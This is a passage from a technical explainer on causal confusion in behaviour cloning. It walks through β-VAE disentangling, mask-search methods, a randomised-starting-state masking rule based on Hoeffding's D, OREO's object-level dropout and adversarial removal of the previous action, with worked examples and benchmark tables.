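The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the code. The second is a penalty for information. It measures how far the encoder's output q(z | x) departs from a fixed reference p(z), in which the coordinates are independent and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

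$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

A coordinate that always outputs the reference values incurs no penalty and carries no information. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.8, and making it more precise by reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the penalty to 2.3. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder, and a higher β penalises precision more heavily.

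Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, offer an explanation of why this should give the cup and the mat separate coordinates. When the encoder is penalised for the information it transmits, it does best to transmit whatever improves the reconstruction most. Some factors are worth encoding more precisely than others, and the encoder can set precision only coordinate by coordinate, which favours giving each factor its own coordinate.

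They illustrated this with images of a blurred white dot at various places on a black background. An ordinary variational autoencoder spread the dot's horizontal and vertical position over four coordinates, while one with β set to 150 used two. In another test, they gave a simplified model the true factors of images of simple shapes and gradually let it use more information. It encoded position first, then size, then shape, and finally rotation.

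The penalty also makes the code less complete. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) splits its average over all images into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x; z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The last term pushes the coordinates towards independence, as we want, but raising β also penalises I(x; z), the information that the code holds about the image. This matters for control because the encoder is trained without regard to the task. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so a code that omits it can still give a good reconstruction, but playing Pong requires seeing the ball. Researchers also disagree about how well β-VAEs separate factors in practice.

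De Haan and colleagues trained the encoder on frames from both the expert's games and random play, so that it would also cover situations the expert never reached. They used the encoder's means as the factors, with 30 coordinates for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. They chose the smallest number of coordinates for each game that still gave good reconstructions, as judged by eye.

### One network for every mask

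A mask G is a list of zeros and ones with one entry per coordinate. With 30 coordinates there are about a billion masks, far too many to train a policy for each. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that accepts any of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, which sets the hidden coordinates to zero. The network also receives the mask, because a zero could otherwise mean either that a factor is hidden or that its value is zero. For example, if the factors are (0.8, −0.3, 1.0) and the mask is (1, 1, 0), the network's input is (0.8, −0.3, 0, 1, 1, 0).

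During training, each coordinate is on or off with equal probability, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the coordinates that are on. It learns to copy the brake light when only the light is visible, and to brake for what it can see on the road when only the road is visible. After training, supplying a mask selects the corresponding policy without retraining.

You can't tell from the training loss which mask is right, because the masks that include the brake light predict best in the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also tried a version that draws masks more often if they fit the demonstrations well. It helped only in the early stages on MountainCar and made no difference on Hopper, the one-legged robot, so most of the benefit came from the search.

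### Searching the masks

The search can use either episode returns or answers from the expert. With returns, the policy attempts the task with some mask, and the learner receives a single number at the end, such as the final score of a game. To avoid trying every mask, the search assumes that each coordinate adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

$$R(G) \approx b + w_1 G_1 + w_2 G_2 + \dots + w_n G_n$$

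For 30 coordinates, this leaves 31 numbers to estimate. After every episode, the learner uses linear regression to fit the weights to all the results so far. It then draws the next mask, keeping coordinate i with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ is the logistic function and the temperature τ controls how much the search explores. The final mask keeps every coordinate with a positive weight.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a car learns from a driver who brakes for pedestrians and red signals. The code has three coordinates: pedestrian, signal and brake light. A test drive includes five pedestrians and five red signals, and the return is the number of correct stops. As in the earlier brake-light example, vision is too unreliable to override the brake light, so any policy that uses the brake-light coordinate never starts to brake. A policy that uses none of the coordinates always drives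 on.

Suppose that the search happens to try these four masks, written in the order pedestrian, signal, light:

- (0, 0, 0) makes 0 stops, so b = 0.
- (1, 1, 0) makes 10 stops, so b + w₁ + w₂ = 10.
- (1, 0, 1) makes 0 stops, so b + w₁ + w₃ = 0.
- (0, 1, 1) makes 0 stops, so b + w₂ + w₃ = 0.

The solution is w₁ = 5, w₂ = 5 and w₃ = −5. Keeping the positive weights gives the mask (1, 1, 0), which hides only the brake light. Four drives were enough to choose among eight masks. For the masks that the search didn't try, the linear model is only partly right:

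| Mask | Predicted stops | Actual stops |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5 | 0 |

The errors don't matter here because the best mask still ranks first. They would matter if a factor helped only in combination with others and did harm without them. Its average effect could then be negative, and the search could drop a true cause.

The code that de Haan and colleagues released for MountainCar follows the same pattern, with three factors and eight masks. It uses ridge regression, which shrinks the weights towards zero. The weights in the example above would become 2.5, 2.5 and −2.5, which gives the same mask. At the code's temperature of 10, the mask for the next drive would include the pedestrian with a probability of only 0.56 and the light with a probability of 0.44, so the search would keep trying different masks.

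The other version asks the expert. The learner first runs policies with random masks and collects the states that they reach. For each state, it measures how much the masked policies disagree with their own average, and it sends the expert the states with the most disagreement. It then scores every mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers. (The published pseudocode favours masks with a high loss, so an implementation has to reverse the sign.)

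In the driving example, a useful state would have a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off. A policy brakes in this state if its mask includes the pedestrian and excludes the brake light; otherwise it drives on. The expert brakes, which favours the masks (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). A second state, with a red signal and the brake light off, favours (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Only the correct mask, (1, 1, 0), agrees with the expert in both states. Each of the expert's answers can be used to score all eight masks without more driving.

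### How well the search worked

The search by returns took only tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper to close most of the reward gap between policies with and without the previous action in their input. De Haan and colleagues found that the final masks kept the true causes and dropped the nuisance variable. The search by expert queries also found the right masks but closed only part of the reward gap. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard way of asking an expert for new labels.

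The Atari games are a harder test because the factors have to come from the β-VAE. With the previous action printed on the screen, the search by returns produced policies for Pong and UpNDown that matched those trained on the clean screen with the same kind of encoder. In Enduro, the search also improved the policy a lot, but not enough to match the one trained on the clean screen.

That comparison leaves out the performance lost by using the encoder. Even on the clean screen, policies that acted from the β-VAE's code scored lower than policies trained directly on the pixels. De Haan and colleagues attribute this loss to training the encoder separately, which kept it from adapting to the policy. The search therefore recovered only the performance lost to the digit. The digit caused a very large drop even from this lower baseline, so the trade-off was worthwhile in these experiments, but it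 would be less attractive where causal confusion is mild.

Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This is plausible in Pong, where a few frames just before the ball arrives decide each point, while agreement can count many frames in which the paddle's movement hardly matters. Park and colleagues later found that accuracy and score don't rise together in Pong, which fits this explanation. The version of the method that needs no reward has worked only on tasks with a few ready-made factors.

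De Haan and colleagues also examined what the Pong mask had kept. They encoded a frame, replaced each coordinate hidden by the mask with a random value, and decoded the result. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the printed digit changed or became unreadable. With a random mask that hid the same number of coordinates, the ball and paddles changed a lot. This is good evidence that the search found the relevant factors rather than improving the score in some other way, although it consists of sample images from a single game.

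Training on random masks might have helped by itself, since it resembles dropout, a technique that hides random inputs during training to make a network more robust. De Haan and colleagues tested this by running the network with every coordinate switched on and no search. On MountainCar and Hopper it beat the ordinary confounded policy but did much worse than the search, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. The Atari comparison may be a little unfair to dropout, because the network had practically no training with all 30 coordinates visible. A random mask of that size is all ones about once in a billion draws.

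Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, combined the same masks and search with a more modern policy of about 84 million parameters. In their simulation, one robot arm picked up a red cube and handed it to a second arm. Six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions during the demonstrations, and the researchers removed them for the test. An ordinary policy completed 89% of the handovers with the extra cubes present, but only 23% without them. With the search, the policy completed 82% without them.

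A random mask with no search achieved 48% success, so part of the improvement came from training on masks. With every coordinate switched on, success fell to 2%, which supports the suspicion about the dropout comparison. Chen and colleagues applied the masks to ordinary image features and dispute the need for disentangling. Their features have 153,600 coordinates, and they admit the search can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. De Haan and colleagues hold that disentangling matters, and found that the search did worse on MountainCar when they mixed the factors together.

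### What the search requires

The version that uses returns has to run untested policies. Random masks hide each factor half of the time, so if the expert relies on ten factors, only about one mask in a thousand shows them all. This is harmless in a video game, but in a real car the early episodes would include drives by policies whose masks hide pedestrians. A conference reviewer of de Haan and colleagues' paper noted that it can be unsafe to collect rewards with a policy that is still learning.

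The search also needs returns. A game computes them automatically, but for a robot arm a person or an extra sensor has to judge each attempt. De Haan and colleagues reply that the search needs only one total per episode, which is less than reinforcement learning usually requires. It also needs few episodes. On Hopper, the imitation method GAIL took about 1,500 episodes to match what the search achieved in tens of episodes.

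Asking the expert avoids the need for a score, but the learner still has to act to find states worth asking about. De Haan and colleagues note that nobody would put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy reaches. The alternative is to show the driver a picture and ask what they would do, but the same reviewer doubted that people can answer reliably out of context.

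Parekh and colleagues avoid both requirements by learning the mask from the demonstrations, together with the policy. Each row of the mask has a fixed total weight, so giving more to one factor leaves less for the others, and ordinary training sets how the weight is divided. They used bounding boxes around the objects as ready-made disentangled factors, alongside features from a standard image network. In simulated and real tasks with distracting objects, most of the weight went to the robot, the target object and the goal. The success rate was up to 15% higher than with the best alternative in familiar scenes, and about 9% higher when the researchers changed the table or the lighting.

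The distracting objects lay in random positions, so they did little to help predict the demonstrator's actions. A brake light, however, predicts the driver's actions better than the road does, so training on demonstrations alone would tend to give it weight. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant features can also end up in the mask when a small dataset contains accidental correlations. In their changed simulated scenes, every method's success also fell by at least 45%. They suspect that the image features, which aren't disentangled, leaked through the mask in small amounts.

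Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that existing ways of fully masking nuisance variables generally require either an expert who can answer queries or access to the expert's reward. Even these may not be enough, because the search can reject a nuisance variable only if the correlation breaks while the search is running. With a brake light this happens automatically, because the policy's own commands control the light. But if the red mat lies under the cup in every trial, a policy that reaches for the mat succeeds as often as one that reaches for the cup, so both factors get positive weights and the final mask keeps both. Somebody would have to move the mat without the cup before the search could tell them apart.

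## Finding nuisance factors from randomised starting states

Pfrommer and colleagues separate the mat from the cup before the expert has moved, when this is easiest. They keep the disentangled code and the mask that de Haan and colleagues introduced, but replace the search with a statistical test. The expert performs the task many times from random starting states, and the test on these recordings determines which coordinates to hide. Their method needs no expert queries, rewards or known causal graph, and never runs a half-trained policy.

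### Why the first step is different

A few seconds into a drive, almost everything in the image depends on what happened earlier. For example, the brake light is on because the driver has just braked, and the driver braked because the car in front was close. A statistical test would therefore detect dependence between the light and nearly every other variable, including the driver's next command.

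At the first step, the variables can be related only through whatever determined how the run began. Pfrommer and colleagues call this unknown source of variation W and liken it to a random seed. For example, W could be the traffic that day. In heavy traffic, a recording tends to begin with a car close in front and the driver's foot already on the brake, so the brake light and the gap to that car are correlated from the first frame.

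An experimenter can often set the physical state, such as the gap between the cars, even though the encoder's coordinates are hard to set by hand. Drawing the starting state S₁ from a random number generator is an intervention that removes the arrow from W to S₁. If a coordinate of the first image still depends on the gap, then the gap influences that coordinate, since heavy traffic no longer affects the gap.

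### From recordings to a masked policy

The method has four steps:

1. A policy that acts at random produces a varied set of images, and the researchers train a β-VAE on them.
2. The expert performs the task N times. Each run begins from a state drawn from a distribution that gives every possible state some chance, such as a uniform distribution.
3. A masking rule compares the starting states, the coordinates and the expert's actions across the N runs, and decides which coordinates to hide.
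4. A policy learns by ordinary behaviour cloning, but every image first passes through the encoder, the mask and the decoder.

In the last step, the decoder turns the masked code back into an image, whereas in de Haan and colleagues' version the policy acts directly on the masked code. Because the brake-light coordinate is fixed at zero, the reconstructed dashboard looks the same in every frame, whether the real light is on or off.

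### The masking rule

Let S₁ˢ be state variable s at the first step, O₁ⁱ coordinate i of the first image, and Aₜᵃ component a of the expert's action at step t. D measures how strongly two variables depend on each other, and γ is a small threshold. The rule keeps coordinate i if

$$D(S_1^s, O_1^i) > \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad D(S_1^s, A_t^a) > \gamma$$

for at least one state variable s, one action component a and one step t from 1 to H. The same state variable has to pass both tests. The number H is the reaction horizon, within which the expert should have responded to anything that matters. If no state variable passes both tests, the rule hides the coordinate at every time step. (The published algorithm marks hidden coordinates with a one, the reverse of the masks described so far.)

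Each run contributes one pair of values to each test. With d state variables, n coordinates and k action components, there are d(n + Hk) tests, and each test takes only milliseconds with a thousand runs.

A coordinate that passes is only a potential cause of the driver's braking. The starting gap might influence the coordinate and the braking separately, in which case the rule keeps a nuisance variable. Pfrommer and colleagues accept this because they want the rule to be conservative. Keeping a nuisance variable leaves an existing problem unsolved, whereas hiding a cause removes information the policy needs.

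### Hoeffding's D

For D they use a measure of dependence that Hoeffding (1948), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Independence*, based entirely on the rank order of the observations. Let F(x, y) be the probability that the first variable is at most x and the second at most y, and let F_X and F_Y be the same for each variable alone. If the variables are independent, F(x, y) equals the product F_X(x)F_Y(y) everywhere. D is the average squared difference between the two, multiplied by 30:

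$$D = 30\int \big(F(x,y) - F_X(x)F_Y(y)\big)^2\, dF(x,y)$$

The factor of 30 makes D equal 1 when one variable always rises with the other, because the integral is then that of (u − u²)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/30. Even-Zohar (2020), in *independence*, omits the factor, so a threshold of 0.001 would be thirty times as strict on that scale.

D is a better choice than ordinary correlation. If a driver brakes for obstacles on either side of the lane, braking may show no correlation with an obstacle's sideways position, even though the driver is responding to it. D detects this kind of dependence. It is also unaffected by the arbitrary units of an encoder's coordinates, because stretching a scale doesn't change the ranks.

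D can be zero even when two variables depend on each other, but such cases are unusual. Even-Zohar constructs some, for example by redrawing the first few binary digits of one number to make the other. They can't occur when the two variables have a joint density. Even-Zohar also gives an equally fast algorithm for a refined version of the test without this flaw.

With a finite number of runs, the estimate of D fluctuates around zero even for independent variables, and it is positive more than a third of the time. Pfrommer and colleagues introduced the threshold γ because no encoder disentangles perfectly, but this noise would make a threshold necessary even with a perfect encoder. Their CartPole experiment used γ = 0.001 and 1,000 expert runs. By the approximation in the SAS manual *The CORR Procedure*, about 4% of independent pairs would exceed that threshold by chance. The rule compares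 each nuisance coordinate with CartPole's four state variables, so it would wrongly keep it about one time in six. Recording more runs reduces this risk.

The opposite error, hiding a variable the expert uses, is more dangerous. Suppose the expert ignores a state variable except in the most extreme 1% of starts, when that variable triggers an emergency stop. D between the variable and the action is then only about 0.0003, so the rule would hide the variable needed to detect the emergency, even with unlimited runs.

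### A worked example

In a simple example, a driver brakes harder as the gap to the car in front shrinks. The only state variable is this gap, which ranges from 0 to 40 metres. The code has two coordinates. One tracks the gap, and the other tracks the brightness of a brake light, which shows how hard the driver was pressing the pedal one step earlier.

In ordinary recordings, half of the runs begin in heavy traffic, with a gap under 20 metres and a light in the brighter half of its range. The other half begin on an open road, with a gap over 20 metres and a dimmer light. Within each group, the gap and the brightness are unrelated. In the randomised recordings, the experimenter draws the gap uniformly from the whole range, whatever the traffic. With unlimited data, the values of D at the first step are:

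| Pair | Ordinary starts | Randomised starts |
|---|---|---|
| Gap and gap coordinate | 1 | 1 |
| Gap and light coordinate | 0.21 | 0 |
| Gap and braking | 1 | 1 |

With ordinary starting states, the gap passes both tests for both coordinates, so the rule keeps the light. When the starting states are randomised, the gap no longer predicts the light's brightness, so the rule hides the light and keeps the gap coordinate.

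The test has to use the first image. By the second step, the light shows how hard the driver braked at the first step, which depended on the gap. The light would then pass both tests despite the random start.

The same rule works for the red mat if a script places the mat and the cup independently at the start of every run. The mat's coordinate then depends only on where the script put it, which doesn't affect the operator's movements. But the mask adds little here, because the two positions also vary independently in the training data, which already favours following the cup under plain cloning. Masking is more useful for the brake light, because the expert's actions restore its correlation with braking one step after the random start.

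### What the theorems guarantee

Pfrommer and colleagues make four assumptions. First, the causal graph stays the same over time, so an arrow from a coordinate to the expert's action exists at the first step if it exists later. Second, the expert responds only to observations that reflect the underlying state. Third, the expert responds to any cause within H steps. H can be as long as the whole run, though a larger H requires more tests. Fourth, the variables have smooth probability densities that change continuously under intervention, which ensures that Hoeffding's test works.

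A deterministic simulator technically violates the fourth assumption, because the next state is an exact function of the last state and action, but this may not matter much in practice. Determinism defeats the PC algorithm because that algorithm tests what a factor adds once the past is known, whereas the masking rule compares two variables at a time without conditioning on any others. The rule still relies on faithfulness to ensure that an influence always leaves some trace in the data.

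By Theorem 1, the rule almost surely hides no cause of the expert's actions as the number of runs goes to infinity, if every starting state has a nonzero probability density. The proof uses chains that run from a state variable to a coordinate to an action. By the second assumption, every cause belongs to such a chain, and by the first and third, the chain begins at the first step and reaches an action within H steps. Changing the state variable therefore changes the distribution of both the coordinate and the action for any fixed value of W.

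However, W is unobserved, so the test can detect only the effect averaged over its values, and the effects at different values could cancel. For example, raising the state variable might make some reading more likely when W is negative and equally less likely when W is positive. These effects cancel if W ranges uniformly from −1 to 1, but a small effect remains if it ranges from −1 to 1.01. The proof shows that exact cancellation happens only at isolated endpoints such as 1, so the dependence remains for almost every range W could have.

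The condition on the starting states is essential. Pfrommer and colleagues note that if every run began in the same state, that state could not vary with anything, and the rule would find no potential causes. It is easier to make the mistake of leaving a single coordinate constant. If no run begins with a pedestrian in view, the pedestrian coordinate does not vary at the first step, and the rule hides it. The theorem also assumes that any D above zero can be detected, so a fixed γ weakens the guarantee for causes as faint as the emergency stop.

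The other two results concern what the random starts add. According to Theorem 2, if the rule would hide a nuisance coordinate with natural starts, it also hides it with randomised ones, because cutting arrows removes paths between variables and never creates any. This argument needs the starting variables to be independent of one another, which a uniform draw ensures but a nonzero density alone does not. For example, if a person drops the mat loosely around the cup, every combination of positions has some chance of occurring, but the mat's coordinate still depends on where the cup is.

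Proposition 3 describes systems, such as the brake-light example, in which random starts are a strict improvement. At the first step, the nuisance coordinate depends only on W, which also influences a state variable that affects the expert's actions. With natural starts, this common cause makes the coordinate pass both tests, however much data there is. Randomising the starts makes the coordinate fail the first test, so the rule hides it.

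### CartPole and Reacher

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks. In both, the expert was a control program that minimised a known cost function, which the learner had no access to. Each policy received the last two images, each 64 by 64 pixels.

In CartPole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a one-metre pole upright. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The researchers added a square to the top-left corner of each image, coloured on a scale from green to red according to the last force applied. The first step had no previous force, so they chose its colour at random. They trained the β-VAE on 5,000 random-policy runs. It had three coordinates and H was 3, so the rule needed only 24 tests.

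Two coordinates mixed the cart's position with the pole's angle, and the third tracked the colour of the square. The mixing did no harm because the expert responds to both position and angle. The third coordinate barely depended on any state variable, with every D below 0.001, so the rule correctly hid only that coordinate.

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a black dot. The nuisance variable was a red dot in the corner that moved like a joystick. Its horizontal and vertical positions showed the last torque at each joint, and its first position was again random. Each image has six factors of variation: two target coordinates, two joint angles and two torques. A code with 12 coordinates separated and reconstructed these factors better than a smaller one. The experiment used 2,000 random-policy runs and 2,000 expert runs.

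The experiments compared the masked policy with plain cloning and with a policy trained on images in which a white patch covered the nuisance feature. Placing the patch requires knowing what to cover, so the white-patch policy's performance indicates roughly how well a perfect mask would do. Over five training runs, the masked policy did much better than plain cloning in both tasks and approached the white-patch policy, though a gap remained in Reacher.

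Pfrommer and colleagues think that imperfect disentanglement probably caused the gap. If some of the red dot's position leaked into a coordinate that the rule kept, the policy could still use it. Blurred reconstructions are another possible cause, because the masked policy receives only what the decoder can redraw, and the target is a small dot. *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, a 2024 survey, notes that learned representations tend to capture what is visually prominent, while the right action often depends on small local details. Training a policy on reconstructions of the hand-masked images would show how much of the gap comes from blur alone.

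The results show that the rule works when its assumptions hold, but the experiments are an easy test. The researchers added both nuisance features themselves, in a corner away from anything the expert responds to. They also drew the first colour and the first dot position at random, so both features meet the condition of Proposition 3 by design.

### Where the method applies

The method requires measuring the true state at the start of every expert run, although the policy itself still needs only images. The list of state variables also has to be complete. Pfrommer and colleagues included the target's position in Reacher's state for this reason. Had they left it out, the coordinates that track the target would not have depended on any listed variable, and the rule would have hidden them from the policy, which needs them to guide the arm to the target.

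The experimenter also has to be able to control the starting state. A person can put a cup where a script specifies, but CartPole's starting state includes two velocities, which are much harder to set on a real machine. Some starting states would be dangerous. If a car starts each run at a random speed and distance from a pedestrian, it will sometimes be too fast and too close for any driver to stop in time. De Haan and colleagues' search puts a half-trained policy in dangerous situations, and this method can put the expert in them too.

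Many nuisance variables depend on the starting state, and the rule keeps them if the state variable they depend on also affects the expert's actions. For example, suppose a driver judges speed from the road and never looks at the speedometer. The starting speed affects both the speedometer reading and the driver's braking, so the reading passes both tests.

Even a correct mask may not stop a policy from copying. Lee's drone switched to copying its measured velocity once it no longer received its last command as input. Velocity is a real cause of the expert's actions, so the rule would correctly keep it, and the policy could go on copying it.

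Later papers seem to have cited the method more than used it. Shao and colleagues only group it with other work in which the imitator observes the misleading variables. Chen and colleagues built on de Haan and colleagues' search, not on random starts. Guo and colleagues, introducing their own method in November 2026, write that nobody has shown any of the earlier fixes they cite to transfer between instances of causal confusion.

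The most similar method in reinforcement learning is from Liu, Cheng and Bogdan's *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026). They also intervene, test each input separately and produce a mask, but they randomise the agent's actions instead of its starting state. They record 80 runs with random actions and 80 with a simple probing policy, then keep the inputs that behave differently in the two sets. With up to 100 distracting inputs, agents trained with this mask matched those with a perfect mask in 11 of 12 settings. In the hardest version of a reaching task, an agent that received every input had an average return of 8, compared with 907 with the method's mask and 925 with the perfect mask.

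These inputs were ready-made numbers, not images, so the experiments did not require disentangling. They do suggest that testing one variable at a time can handle far more distractions than CartPole or Reacher contain. But the mask of Liu and colleagues has a different purpose, which is to identify the inputs that the agent's actions can affect. In a car, it would keep the brake light, which the driver controls, and hide the traffic signals, which the driver doesn't.

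## Training the policy not to rely on nuisance cues

Other researchers think the problem can be solved without disentangling the factors in an image or running experiments to find out which ones matter. They train the policy offline on fixed recordings, but change the training so that the policy can less easily use nuisance cues to predict the expert's actions.

Engineers sometimes already know which variable misleads the policy, as Wen and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper. If it is the previous action, training can target it directly, without a search for the misleading variable.

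### Hiding whole objects at random

Park and colleagues' method, object-aware regularisation (OREO), hides randomly chosen objects from the policy during training. It uses a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) to group the parts of an image that belong to the same object. Like the β-VAE, the VQ-VAE compresses and reconstructs images, but it describes each part of the image with an entry from a fixed list instead of with continuous coordinates.

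The encoder turns a game frame of 84 by 84 pixels into a grid of roughly ten by ten cells, with a vector hᵢ for each cell. The list, or codebook, holds 512 prototype vectors. The model replaces each hᵢ with the nearest prototype, whose number becomes the cell's code:

$$q(i) = \arg\min_k \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert$$

The decoder d then has to redraw the frame x from the prototypes alone. Training minimises

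$$\lVert x - d(e)\rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[h] - e\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[e] - h\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The second term therefore updates only the prototypes, moving them towards the encoder's outputs, and the third updates only the encoder, moving its outputs towards their prototypes. The weight β is 0.25 and is unrelated to the β of a β-VAE.

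Because the codebook is small, things that look alike tend to share a code. Park and colleagues found that the paddles in Pong had the same or similar codes, as did the carrots in Gopher. The code therefore works as a rough object label, although nobody labelled any objects.

The policy trains in a second stage. For each frame, OREO tosses a coin for every code in the codebook, and hides all cells whose code comes up tails. If the digits of the scoreboard have code 17, for example, they all disappear together or all stay. The loss is the usual one, computed on what remains:

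$$L = -\log \pi\big(a \mid f(x) \odot M\big)$$

M is the mask over the cells, and f is a second encoder that starts as a copy of the VQ-VAE's encoder and is then trained with the policy. Training doubles the visible features to keep their average size the same, and no features are hidden at deployment.

The second encoder makes a large difference. On eight Atari games, policies that acted on the VQ-VAE's fixed features averaged 41% on the earlier scale, where a human player scores 100%. Plain cloning averaged 71%, and OREO averaged 100%. A VQ-VAE seems to lose too much detail for a policy to act well on its features, but its codes are good enough for choosing what to hide from the policy.

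Ordinary dropout also hides features at random, but it switches off each number in the feature map independently. At a dropout rate of one half, a cue carried by four numbers is fully hidden in only one training pass out of 16 on average, and the policy can still use it in the other 15. A cue carried by twenty numbers is almost never fully hidden. OREO hides a cue in half of the passes, however many cells it fills, provided those cells share a code. If the cue covers two codes, OREO fully hides it in a quarter of the passes.

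### Why hiding a cue could help

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, OREO would not solve the problem, because the network could learn a different response to each combination of visible objects. When the brake light is visible, the best prediction of the driver's command still depends on it, and the light is always visible at deployment. OREO can therefore only work by changing what a real network learns during training.

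The earlier brake-light example suggests why hiding a nuisance cue during training can help. A network that already follows the light has a loss of about 0.10. Learning to recognise pedestrians with 95% accuracy would lower that only to about 0.05, so training does little to encourage it. With the light hidden, the same improvement lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, a reduction about ten times as large. Hiding the light may therefore produce a policy that recognises pedestrians much better. Once that recognition is more than 98% accurate, it outweighs the light in the policy's decisions even when both are available.

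This is only a possible explanation of how OREO works, but it fits what Park and colleagues saw in the racing game Enduro. The network trained with OREO was active around the approaching cars, unlike the network trained with plain behaviour cloning.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, provide separate evidence that the ease of using an input matters, as well as the information it carries. They trained simulated robot arms on an endless stream of new demonstrations and changed only the scale of the inputs, for example by multiplying all position coordinates by 10 or 0.1. The information was identical and the losses were almost indistinguishable, but success rates differed substantially. Evidently, training choices can greatly affect which inputs a policy relies on while barely changing the loss.

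### The Atari results

Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. They compared it with several generic ways of hiding or disturbing the input. DropBlock hides small square blocks of the feature map, Cutout hides a random square of the image, and RandomShift moves the whole image by a few pixels. The scores are averages over eight training runs, on the same human scale:

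| Method | Median, with digit | Mean, with digit | Mean, clean screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 44.1% | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Cutout | 42.0% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Dropout | 47.4% | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| RandomShift | 47.6% | 88.1% | 91.7% |
| DropBlock | 49.8% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| OREO | 51.2% | 105.6% | 114.9% |

OREO had the best score in 15 of the 27 games and beat plain cloning in 25. A method that tried to estimate each code's causal contribution from the recordings alone did worse than random play, with a mean of −46%.

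The improvement was uneven across games, which is why the mean rose by 32 points and the median by only 7. The score more than doubled in Enduro, from 241 to 523, but fell in Asterix from 292 to 181. DropBlock, which uses no information about objects, achieved more than half of the gain in the mean.

The last column of the table shows that printing the digit lowered the mean by 9 points for both plain cloning and OREO. So on average, OREO did not make policies less sensitive to the digit, the one nuisance variable the researchers added. Its advantage may come from reducing reliance on nuisance variables that were already on the screen, such as Pong's scoreboard, or simply from better visual features.

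OREO also helped in CARLA, a driving simulator, where policies learned from 150 demonstrations. Success rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on full routes with traffic and pedestrians. Dropout reached 59% and 26% on the same two tasks. When the Atari policies received four frames instead of one, OREO's mean on eight games was 87%, compared with 62% for plain cloning. The extra frames still lowered OREO's score, which had been 100% on the same games with a single frame.

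OREO's benefit was smaller in an independent test. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people playing 15 Atari games, whereas Park and colleagues had used recordings of a trained program. With the digit on the screen, OREO improved on plain cloning by 11.3% on average (median 7.0%), but did worse in four games. Across the 14 games that appear in both papers, OREO's average gain works out at about 22% in the original results and between 10% and 11% in the new ones. In Enduro, the gain fell from 117% to 6%.

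The demonstrations may explain much of this difference, since a program's play could contain regularities that human play lacks. OREO still performed better on average, and combining it with a record of where the player was looking raised the gain to 29.3%.

### Removing the last action from the representation

OREO treats every object alike, whereas Wen and colleagues' 2020 method specifically removes information about the expert's previous action. It splits the policy into an encoder E, which turns the observations into an embedding eₜ, and a decoder F, which turns the embedding into an action. A copycat policy needs an embedding that contains the previous action.

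A simple way to prevent this is to train a third network D, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the embedding, while training the encoder to make D fail. But the present action is usually the same as the previous one, so this would also remove information the policy needs to predict the present action. In the brake-light example, the previous and present commands differ in 2% of frames. If the embedding contained no information about the previous command, the policy could predict the present command correctly at most 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

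Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary D the present action as well. If the driver is braking now, D can already predict with 98% accuracy that the driver was braking a moment ago. An embedding that records a pedestrian doesn't improve this prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to remove the pedestrian. An embedding that records the brake light makes the prediction certain, and the encoder can prevent this only by dropping the light. Formally, the encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ), the uncertainty that remains about the previous action given the embedding and the present action.

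The full training problem is

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(F(e_t), a_t\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) - \alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The second is an information penalty like that of a β-VAE. The last is the adversary's error in predicting the previous action from the embedding's mean μₜ and the current action. D is trained to reduce this error and E to increase it. The weights λ and α balance the three terms.

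Wen and colleagues tested the method on the six simulated robots described earlier. The table gives average rewards, including those for two reduced versions of the method:

| Robot | Plain clone | Information penalty only | Adversary without present action | Full method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 2030 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |
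| Hopper | 293 | 473 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 | 962 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |

The full method beat plain behaviour cloning on every robot. Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference in Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, but none in Walker2D. In HalfCheetah, the information penalty alone was enough.

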